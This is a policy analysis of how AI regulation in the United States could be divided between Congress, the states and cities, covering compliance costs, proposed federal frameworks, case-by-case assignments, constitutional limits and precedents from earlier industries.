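Small firms have a better case against the patchwork than large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1.4 million compliance bill would be 14 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and trivial for Google. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune, 2026) argues that differing state laws therefore protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the burden on small firms as the most robust finding about the EU's privacy law, and adds that large firms benefited from the resulting market concentration.

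State lawmakers have partly addressed this by limiting SB 53's safety frameworks and the Illinois audits to large frontier developers. IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Illinois law covers, supported it. Engine objects that rules written for the largest models still affect startups that build on them. They could, for example if developers pass on their costs, but Engine gives no figures.

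Chatbot laws are a more serious problem for startups. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes nearly 100 bills with "increasingly fragmented" requirements. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills tend to require stronger age checks and more parental control. Oregon lets individuals sue, which could ruin a small company, and Engine reports that Georgia's law has no exemption for chatbots embedded in other products. A tutoring or translation startup could fall under several of these laws even if it doesn't train a model.

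There is little evidence on how small firms have responded. In a survey cited by Crenshaw and Richards, 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the litigation and compliance costs of conflicting state and local rules. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and the organization that published them campaigns for preemption. The App Association conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain," according to S&P Global.

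### Investment and uncertainty

Private AI investment in the United States has so far grown alongside state regulation. *Regulating AI*, by Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), puts it at $100 billion in 2024, and *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports that it had reached $285.9 billion by 2025. Wagener had predicted that AI innovation would slow "to a crawl" if states kept passing conflicting laws, and these totals show no sign of that. But they do not show how much companies would have invested under a single national rule, and large companies could have driven the growth while some startups found no funding. Many of the laws were also too new to have had much effect by 2025.

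Rules that keep changing may do more damage than rules that differ between states. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told DC Journal that "what really harms innovation is regulatory uncertainty, rather than more complicated compliance regimes." In Colorado, for example, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the state's 2024 AI act, a court paused its enforcement, and legislators replaced it only weeks before the deadline. Companies that prepared early may have spent money on duties that never took effect.

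Federal attempts to remove state laws can add to the uncertainty. Thomas Hemphill, a professor at the University of Michigan-Flint, pointed out in the same DC Journal article that President Trump's December 2025 order could leave companies unsure which state laws the government would challenge. While a challenge is pending, a company has to obey the law and plan for the possibility that it might be struck down.

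## Assigning AI problems to federal or state government

Differing state rules cause the most trouble when one product serves the whole country, and very little when a law applies only to one state's courts or one city's police. Assigning AI as a whole to one level of government therefore makes little sense. Congress can assign particular problems instead, but it needs a way to decide which level should handle each one.

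Bullock doubts that a simple formula exists, but he offers a rule of thumb in *AI Federalism*: the states' case is strongest on purely local matters of health, safety and welfare, and the federal case is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Many problems involve both local and federal concerns. Airport noise, for example, bothers the neighbors but comes from planes that fly between states. More specific questions can help with these mixed cases.

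### Six questions to ask

1. Does the harm cross state lines? If so, the federal government has the stronger claim, because a state has little reason to prevent harm to people elsewhere.
2. Does judging the problem require secret information or rare expertise? This also favors the federal government, which has the intelligence and can gather scarce specialists in one agency.
3. Must a company build the product one way for the whole country? If so, the strictest state's rule can become everyone's rule, which is a reason for Congress to decide. If the company can change a setting for each state, the states can differ.
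4. Do local conditions or values differ? If they do, a uniform rule will suit some places badly, and the states should usually decide.
5. Which level already regulates the activity? That level has staff, precedents and contact with the people affected, so it should keep the lead unless the other answers point strongly the other way.
6. What happens if the assigned level does nothing? The answer shows how much power the other level needs as a backup. If inaction could lead to a disaster, the backup level should have its own rules in force from the start.

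Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the division of labor between federal and state government as a spectrum, on which federal authority should grow as a market becomes more national. They found that differing state laws have not usually been enough to justify federal preemption. The industry also had to form a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweighed the benefits of local choice.

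When the answers conflict, it often helps to divide the problem into smaller tasks. In medical AI, for example, one government could regulate the safety of a diagnostic program and another could regulate a doctor's duty to check its results. Even then, people who agree on every answer can still disagree about how much uniformity is worth.

### Federal rules for building models, state rules for using them

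Under the most common proposal, the federal government would govern how companies build AI models, and the states would govern how people use them. A 2024 article in Lawfare separated state bills on developing models from bills on deploying them. Early the next year, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault 2025). It proposed that Congress make the laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models" and that states enforce their consumer protection, criminal, civil rights and antitrust laws.

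The later a16z plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, adds that states should keep the power to decide injury claims and may take the lead in insurance and education. The White House framework of March 2026 also reserves the regulation of AI development for the federal government, but it would limit states' power to regulate its use as well. It says states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

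The proposal would spare model developers conflicting demands by giving them one national rule, while letting states deal with harm where it occurs. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few companies do it, whereas *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* estimates that people build hundreds of thousands or even millions of AI systems a year. Fu and Phillips-Robins also found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, partly because the initial costs are high.

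Andreessen Horowitz also argues that governments should mostly leave development alone. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot" and says that regulating harm "aims straight at the target." It argues that a ban on fraud prevents fraud better than a rule making every toolmaker assess how criminals might misuse its product. This is persuasive for fraud, which prosecutors can punish afterwards, but much less so for a biological attack, which may kill thousands of people before anyone is punished.

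The two arguments together could leave development almost unregulated, because assigning it to Congress doesn't ensure that Congress will regulate it. The firm's roadmap would have Congress require developers to disclose basic facts, such as who built a model, when it came out and which languages it supports. It also suggests a federal office to test for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't include a requirement for safety plans.

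### Where the distinction breaks down

Advocates of the proposal draw the line in different places. The White House framework would keep states out of "AI development," while the draft Great American AI Act refers to the development of an AI model. Neil Chilson argued in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the word "model" greatly narrows the bill. If a small company builds a hiring program on top of an OpenAI model, Colorado's SB 189 could treat the company as a developer because it makes software for decisions about people. Under the draft federal act, the company would be deploying a model that someone else developed, so Colorado could still regulate it. The White House's broader wording might protect the company from Colorado's law.

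A rule about use can also force a company to change how it builds a model. Bullock suggested that companies might realistically be able to comply with some state laws protecting children from chatbots only by changing how they train the model. Chilson replied that a chatbot's operator has many other options, such as filtering the chatbot's output, giving the model standing instructions, restricting children's accounts and directing users in crisis to human help. He pointed to Idaho's law, which requires operators to provide disclosures, suicide protocols and privacy tools, and exempts a model's developer from liability for another company's violations.

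Chilson is right about laws like Idaho's, but a stricter law could have a different effect. If a state punished an operator every time its chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, filters might not be reliable enough, and the operator might need a model trained to avoid such replies. An operator that licensed its model would have to ask the developer to retrain it, find another model, or stop serving children in that state. If the developer retrained it, the state's rule on use would change a product sold nationwide.

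Critics of state laws and critics of preemption both cite this problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* warns states that a rule on use can fragment the market as much as a direct rule on models if it forces design changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) grants that the distinction has "some intuitive appeal" but says it "breaks down under scrutiny" because developers do the core safety work, such as fixing a biased or dangerous model. If states can't regulate that work, they may be unable to correct the cause of a harm they are responsible for preventing.

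A legislator can test a proposed state rule by asking whether a company that licenses its model from someone else could obey it. If so, the rule probably concerns use. If not, the rule affects a national product, and the case for a federal decision is stronger. The answer may change as filters improve, and courts may read "development" differently, but legislators can at least use the test to identify the laws most likely to cause problems.

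Congress could also divide authority by subject. Bullock described a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball that would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years, in exchange for federal transparency rules. With this approach, Congress wouldn't have to separate building AI from using it, but it would still have to define each subject carefully. Bullock thought "mental health", for example, was far too broad if the aim was to override laws on AI therapy.

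### Eight cases

The six questions suggest the following assignments. The backup level of government would act if the lead failed, and in most cases would also keep some of its own rules in force.

| Problem | Lead | Backup | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Federal | State | Whether states may keep any rules on development |
| Theft of model weights | Federal | State | Little dispute about the lead |
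| Medical AI | Federal for devices, state for medical practice | State for devices, federal for medical practice | Who should regulate therapy chatbots |
| Election deepfakes | State | Federal | Whether states may treat AI fakes more strictly than other fakes |
| State agencies' own use of AI | State | Federal | Little dispute about the lead |
| Hiring discrimination | State | Federal | Whether hiring software needs rules of its own |
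| Companion chatbots for minors | State, until Congress sets a floor | Federal | Which level should lead |
| Compensation for injury | State | Federal | Whether developers should pay for harm done by users |

#### Dangerous capabilities and stolen models

Testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, suits the federal government. Such a weapon could kill people in any state, and evaluators may need classified information to judge the danger. Companies release the same model nationwide, and local values hardly matter. The federal government already does this kind of testing through CAISI. Even Andreessen Horowitz, which is wary of regulating AI development, suggests federal tests of this kind.

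States cannot replace these tests, but their laws on safety plans and incident reports can serve as a backup. The White House would bar these laws, partly on national security grounds. National security is a good reason for the federal government to lead, but a weaker reason to bar state disclosure rules before Congress has passed any of its own.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The most capable thieves may work for foreign governments, and a US state is poorly placed to detect or deter them. Different state security standards would also be awkward for a company that keeps copies of the same weights in several states. States can still prosecute theft and require developers to explain how they protect the weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft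 Great American AI Act would require safety plans to cover the security of weights, much as state laws already do.

#### Medicine, elections and state agencies

Responsibility for medical AI is easier to assign in two parts. The FDA should lead on whether a diagnostic program is safe to sell, because it employs thousands of scientists and federal law already bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from federal ones. States should decide whether a doctor must review the program's results and whether an insurer may use AI to deny a claim, since they license doctors and regulate much of health insurance.

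Therapy chatbots are harder to assign to the federal or state government. A company can call its product a wellness companion, which may keep it outside the FDA's authority. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, Nevada and Utah have passed laws on the use of chatbots for mental health. States have a good claim to regulate these chatbots because they already decide who may practice therapy, though a chatbot company would prefer one national definition of therapy.

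States should lead on election deepfakes because they run elections and know their own calendars and candidates. In 2024 alone, 17 states restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it, according to a count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Federal officials are the better backup when a fake concerns a national race or comes from a foreign government. The White House framework could cast doubt on some of these laws, because banning a misleading AI advertisement that would be lawful with a human impersonator might be the kind of burden the framework opposes. Supporters of the bans would reply that AI makes such fakes cheaper and more convincing.

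The White House agrees that states should govern their own agencies' use of AI. This use can have serious consequences for residents. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) examined 30 cases of government AI and found that states often use it to control access to services, particularly in welfare and public health.

States do not always supervise themselves well. New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found in 2025 that the state lacked an effective framework for governing AI in its agencies (City & State, 2026). Federal agencies can back states up by enforcing civil rights law and checking the programs they help fund.

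#### Hiring, children and injuries

The federal government and the states already forbid discrimination in hiring. The dispute is over whether AI hiring tools also need special rules, such as audits before an employer uses them. Andreessen Horowitz says civil rights law should apply to a tool that discriminates, and it warns that audits and impact assessments require time and money that startups don't have. The case for special rules is that rejected applicants may never learn that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Fu and Phillips-Robins also note that courts usually hold the employer liable, and only after discrimination has occurred, while the software's supplier is harder to sue.

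States should lead on any special rules for AI hiring tools, since employers make hiring decisions locally and no federal statute requires audits of these tools. Some states are already active. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), for example, describes an increasingly complex set of rules for California employers. The EEOC remains a useful backup because it can act in states with weak laws. The main argument for a federal lead is that a large employer may use the same tool in every state. That argument will become stronger if states begin to demand incompatible audits.

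Companion chatbots simulate a continuing relationship by asking about users and remembering what they say. States have done most of the legislating. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* counts 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. It says more than half of those states have enacted at least one law. Regulators have also used older laws. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general warned companies that "sycophantic and delusional" replies could violate consumer and privacy laws, and that the FTC opened an inquiry.

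Supporters of a federal lead can point out that children use the same chatbots everywhere and that a child in a state without a law needs protection too. The White House wants Congress to require age checks and parental controls. Supporters of state leadership can reply that Congress has not passed such a law and that people disagree about what children should be allowed to do. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* opposes broad age restrictions because they could keep children and adults from using chatbots to express themselves. Andreessen Horowitz would bar children under 13 who lack a parent's consent but opposes blanket bans on minors.

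States should lead for now, because most of these protections are settings that an operator can vary by state. If Congress passes a minimum standard, the FTC could enforce it and states could add to it. A federal limit on what states can require would be riskier while so little is known about which protections work, because any mistake would apply nationwide.

The difficulty of separating how AI is built from how it is used is clearest in compensation for injury. State courts hear most injury claims, and a claim of defective design is about how the company built the product. A large verdict in one state could lead a developer to change its model for everyone. The White House would stop states from penalizing developers when others use their models to break the law. This would protect a developer from liability for crimes it could not prevent, but it might also protect one that ignored an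 obvious danger.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin take a different approach in the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims under federal law. Public Knowledge doubts the law is necessary, since existing product liability law may already cover these injuries. States should keep primary responsibility for liability unless Congress creates a working replacement, because without state claims many injured people would have no way to recover their losses. A federal claim could serve as a backup where state law proves inadequate.

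### Cities

Cities can also regulate AI, within the powers their states give them. They have a strong claim to govern their own services. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), for instance, announced a pause on generative AI in New York City's schools. Regulating private companies is harder, as the city's experience with hiring software shows.

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by sex, race and ethnicity each year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

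Few employers have published audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can therefore decide that its tool is exempt and publish nothing. Some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

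In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective." The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Some of these failures had little to do with scarce expertise, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

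The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and has proposed a rule on AI chatbots. A state that lets its cities regulate AI could help them by sharing technical staff and by regularly checking their enforcement, as the comptroller did here.

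## What the Constitution allows each level to do

Courts can strike down a division of authority even if it is good policy. The Constitution limits what Congress may demand of states, what states may do to businesses in other states, and how Congress and the states may regulate speech. Most of the leading cases concern subjects other than AI, such as pork, sports betting and radioactive waste, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

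### Congress's power and the displacement of state law

Congress can almost certainly regulate AI under its power over interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing, taken together, could affect the national market. Selling access to an AI model nationwide is much more clearly interstate commerce.

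Express, field and conflict preemption all require a federal law. Rubenstein stresses that the absence of federal law does not preempt state law, so states may regulate AI unless an older federal statute or the Constitution stops them.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, might override some state AI laws. It protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim that its algorithm had recommended a dangerous video. Other appeals courts have treated such algorithms as neutral tools that the statute protects. A state law on AI recommendations may therefore be upheld in one part of the country but not in another. Rubenstein wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated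 material.

If Congress's intent is unclear, courts may apply a presumption against preemption, under which a state law survives unless Congress had a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace it. Rubenstein warned that judges apply the presumption inconsistently. The Supreme Court used it in a 2008 case about an express preemption clause, but in a 2016 case about another such clause it declined to and looked only at the wording. Judges are also more willing to apply it to subjects that states have traditionally regulated, and AI laws are hard to classify. California's SB 1047, for example, would have protected residents' safety, a traditional state task, by regulating models of national importance. Members of Congress who want a state law to survive should therefore protect it in the text rather than rely on the presumption.

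A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has given it the authority and only through a binding rule or order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks therefore does not preempt state law. Rubenstein expected courts to strike down many federal AI rules, because the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and to demand clear authority for major policies. If a court strikes down a rule, any preemption that depends on it ends.

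### Orders to state governments

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018), the Supreme Court first stated the anticommandeering rule explicitly in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had told states to either regulate radioactive waste as it instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a law that required state and local police to run background checks on handgun buyers. Under the same rule, Congress could not make California's attorney general enforce a federal testing rule for AI models, though it could invite the attorney general to do so.

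*Murphy*, the 2018 sports betting case, applied the anti-commandeering rule to federal orders that forbid states to act. The Court rejected as "empty" the sports leagues' distinction between telling a state what it must do and telling it what it must not do. This is a problem for a federal law that, like the moratorium proposed in 2025, bans state AI laws without imposing duties on companies.

Defenders of a bare ban can reasonably reply that, under *Murphy*, Congress can preempt state law by giving rights to private actors as well as by restricting them, a point the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog at Reason, emphasized. In *Murphy*, the Court approved of a statute that stops states from regulating airlines' prices and routes, because in effect it gives airlines a right to choose them. Congress could argue that a moratorium gives AI companies a similar right to operate without AI-specific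 state rules. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, thought the commerce power clearly allowed the 2025 moratorium, but he did not discuss *Murphy*. Because the moratorium never became law, no court has decided the question. Congress could avoid most of the risk by writing duties for AI companies into the same statute, or at least by stating the companies' right explicitly.

Congress can also give states a role without commanding them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could ban private sports betting except under state programs that meet federal standards. It could also require a federal audit before a company releases a frontier model, but accept an audit under a state program of equal quality. If a state declined to set up a program, federal officials would handle the audits. *Murphy* also allows evenhanded rules on activities that both governments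 and companies engage in, so Congress could probably apply the same facial recognition rule to state agencies and private firms.

### Conditions on federal grants

Congress can offer states money in return for policies that it could not order them to adopt. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025) examines grant conditions under three requirements: Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition must relate to the grant's purpose, and it must not coerce the states.

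Seven justices found coercion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money. That money was more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent. The Court ruled the threat unconstitutional but still let Congress withhold the new expansion money from states that refused to expand.

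According to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts of the 2025 moratorium put broadband funding at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new money. This weakened any claim of coercion, because a state could refuse the new money and keep both its AI laws and its existing grants. The condition was easier to challenge as unrelated to the grant, since a law on hiring software, for instance, has little to do with broadband.

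The president has less freedom than Congress to set conditions on federal funding. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that an executive order cannot add a condition that Congress has not authorized. In a recent example Bullock described, the Department of Transportation tried to make grant recipients cooperate in enforcing immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending. Bullock cautioned that a higher court might disagree.

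### State laws that burden interstate commerce

The dormant Commerce Clause limits states even when Congress has passed no law. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina divided it into rules against discrimination, excessive burdens and regulation beyond a state's borders.

The rule against discrimination stops states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. Under it, New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii could not reserve a tax break for liquor made from Hawaiian crops. A state AI law that required audits only of out-of-state developers would probably fail too, but even critics of state AI laws mostly accept that these laws treat companies from every state alike.

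A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be struck down under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost that case. It had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state, and the only benefit it could identify was to the growers themselves. Iowa later lost a case over its ban on 65-foot trucks, which neighboring states allowed. The Court did not believe these trucks were more dangerous than the shorter ones Iowa permitted. Mezzina concluded that judges look for warning signs, such as severe disruption or far-fetched benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that burdens and benefits cannot be weighed against each other because they have no common measure.

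The third rule stops a state from regulating business done entirely outside its borders. Companies used to argue that a state law was invalid if it had large practical effects in other states. Pork producers made that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), against a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The justices unanimously rejected it, according to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*. California was regulating sales within the state, even though farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to change their barns to keep selling there.

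The rule still has some force after *Ross*. A state may not tie its prices to those in other states, as some liquor laws did. In 2025 a federal appeals court also struck down a Minnesota law that controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers outside the state. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, argues that a state law may also be invalid if it directly regulates conduct elsewhere. In Mezzina's example, California may ban the sale of pork from mistreated pigs, but would be on weaker ground if it outlawed mistreating a pig in Iowa whose meat later reached California.

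The justices disagreed in *Ross* about the *Pike* test. Four of them thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden, because they could change all their farms, raise some pigs separately for California or stop selling there. The other five disagreed, but one of them joined two colleagues in refusing to weigh such a burden against moral and health benefits. The remaining four, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider under *Pike*, according to the Federalist Society. Mezzina said that a rule for interpreting divided decisions may require lower courts to follow the four justices who found no substantial burden, even though a majority rejected their view.

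### Whether state AI laws are vulnerable

The December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws under this doctrine. Commentators disagree about whether AI companies can adapt to different states' laws as easily as pork producers can.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that small AI developers often cannot withdraw from a state or pass on the cost of complying with its laws. A developer that publishes an open model, which anyone can download and run, cannot keep people in one state from using it. A company that offers its model free cannot recover the cost by raising prices. Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, also doubt that safety protocols and audits make anyone safer. If a judge agreed, laws requiring them would have little benefit to weigh against their cost.

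Kevin Frazier argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that AI differs from pork because it is difficult to train separate models for different states, while a farmer can afford to build new pens for California. Farlow argued that a patchwork of state laws would almost certainly be an excessive burden if it halted AI development. But he did not discuss *Ross*, and AI investment is growing, with no sign of a halt.

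The Harvard Law Review essay replies that companies can now adapt their products to each state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Websites have since gained tools to locate users and switch features on or off for them. Mezzina recalled that when CNN challenged a California rule on captions for online videos, California could answer that CNN could show captions only to Californians. AI products can also change in response to state law. Minnesota's 2026 ban on tools that create fake nude images had already changed xAI's Grok by September, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, which predicted that features would increasingly differ between states.

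Bullock argued that judges are unlikely to overrule a legislature on whether New York's RAISE Act makes people safer, because that is a policy judgment. He also pointed out that the Court in *Pike* distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. Neither part of his defense of the state laws depends on whether companies can adapt.

The two sides' arguments fit different kinds of law. An operator can vary a chatbot's age checks by state, so the Harvard essay is persuasive about most chatbot rules. Frazier's argument would be strong against a state that dictated training methods. It is much weaker against a law that only requires a safety plan, because a company can publish one plan for the whole country without changing its model. Open models are the hardest case, since a state might hold developers responsible for users they never sought and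 cannot exclude.

Opponents of state AI laws have looked for other constitutional arguments. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts ask whether a state law structurally obstructs interstate commerce, not just whether it burdens that commerce. Courts have not adopted this as a separate test. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that laws like California's might raise questions under other clauses, including one that requires states to respect each other's laws.

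### Free speech

The First Amendment binds Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. A state AI rule that violates free speech would still violate it if Congress enacted the same rule.

Disclosure laws are open to challenge because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a government makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, but stricter when it requires opinions on controversial subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a state law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Perault and Ramaswamy think duties to discuss AI safety impose similar burdens. But so far xAI has failed to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training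 data. California is defending that law on appeal, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

Laws on what AI may produce raise a different free-speech question. Kosseff's *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) explains that Minnesota's ban allows the attorney general to seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets a user make a fake nude image. The law imposes strict liability, so the state need not prove that the company knew about the image. xAI sued in July 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge refused to block the law because the company had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and left the First Amendment question open. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification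 ban* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a company with a real fear of such harm would have sued sooner. Kosseff expects the appeal to clarify what an AI company must know before a state can punish it, and the answer would matter just as much for a federal ban.

### A California safety law and a Texas company

Suppose California requires any company that offers a frontier model to Californians to publish its plan for preventing catastrophic harm. A company in Austin trains its model in Texas, sells access in California and does not want to publish a plan. A court might work through its objections as follows:

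1. **Preemption.** The company would probably lose, because no federal statute sets rules for such plans. An executive order opposing state AI laws would not help it, since an order by itself does not preempt state law.
2. **Discrimination.** California applies the same duty to its own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so this objection would fail.
3. **Regulation beyond the state's borders.** The company wrote its safety policies in Texas, but the duty applies because it sells in California. After *Ross*, effects in Texas are not enough to make the law invalid.
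4. **Excessive burden.** The company could publish one plan for every state. If five developers each spent $1 million on their plans, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be less than 2 percent of the $290 million or more that pork producers faced in *Ross*. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, worried about states demanding paperwork before a release but conceded that the burden might not be a large obstacle under a balancing test. The company could argue that plans do not improve safety, though a judge would probably leave that question to the legislature.
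5. **Due process.** A state may not punish someone with whom it has no connection. Jay's example was an Idaho fine for a Virginian who eats stinky cheese in England. The Austin company has customers in California, so it could not make this argument.
6. **Free speech.** This is the company's best objection. California would say that it wants facts about a commercial product, such as which tests the company runs. The company would reply that describing catastrophic risks means taking a position on a disputed subject. The outcome might depend on how much opinion the law demands.

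The anticommandeering rule and the limits on grants would not help the company, because they restrict the federal government and not California.

The real SB 53 is less clear about its reach than this example. Matt Perault noted on the a16z panel that it has no provision limiting it to models developed or deployed in California. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer, answered that state courts often read such a limit into a broadly worded law to keep it constitutional. Small changes to the imaginary law would also make it easier to challenge:

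| Change to the California law | Most likely objection |
|---|---|
| It exempts companies with headquarters in California | Discrimination |
| It bars release in any state until the company files its plan in California | Regulation beyond the state's borders |
| It covers a Texas company that has never sought users in California | Regulation beyond the state's borders, and due process |
| It dictates how the company trains its model | Excessive burden |
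| It makes the company state that its model is dangerous | Free speech |
| Congress sets a federal ceiling for safety plans, and California's law is stricter | Preemption |

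## What earlier industries show about sharing authority

Under the Constitution, Congress can divide authority with the states in many ways, and it has tried most of them in other industries. Some of these arrangements have lasted more than fifty years, so their strengths and faults are easier to judge than those of any AI proposal.

| Industry | Federal role | What states may do |
|---|---|---|
| Health privacy | Sets minimum rules | Pass stricter rules |
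| Car emissions | Sets national standards | California may go further with a waiver, and other states may copy it |
| Radioactive materials | Sets standards and reviews state programs | License and inspect users, by agreement |
| Medical devices | Approves the riskiest devices before sale | Let patients sue over violations of federal rules |
| Prescription drugs | Approves drugs and their labels | Let patients sue over poor warnings |
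| Commercial email | Sets rules for senders | Ban false or deceptive messages |
| National banks' mortgages, 2004 to 2010 | Exempted the banks from most state lending laws | Enforce general contract, injury and criminal law |
| Airline fares and service | Bars state rules and leaves fares to the market | Enforce the airlines' own contracts |

### Whether Congress writes its own rule first

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, with earlier technologies, Congress did not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. It usually preempted state law for one of three reasons: to keep state laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain an outlier state, or to make use of federal expertise. It rarely took over a whole policy area, and it often later moved the boundary between federal and state authority.

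Timing also mattered, as Congress tended to act after conflicting state laws had started to multiply but before they were entrenched, when companies feared many state rules more than a single federal one. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers asked Congress to override the many state bills on nutrition labels. State leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and enforced from a distance. Congress won support by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

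When Congress overrides state laws, the federal rules meant to replace them may take years to apply. In July 2016, Vermont became the first state to enforce a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a statute that overrode it and provided for a much weaker federal label. State labeling laws lost their force immediately, but food companies did not have to use the federal label until 2022. The gap harmed few people, since experts broadly agreed that the food was safe. A similar gap in rules on dangerous AI models could do more harm.

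Congress has also preempted state law without replacing it. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) offered this as a model for overriding state AI bills. But unlike a tax ban, which costs states revenue, a ban on safety rules can leave people exposed to harm. The extensions also suggest that a temporary AI moratorium might not expire on schedule.

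Thierer supported preemption of state AI laws by citing aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. All of these industries have federal safety regulators, so they are better precedents for a national AI standard than for a moratorium on state laws without one.

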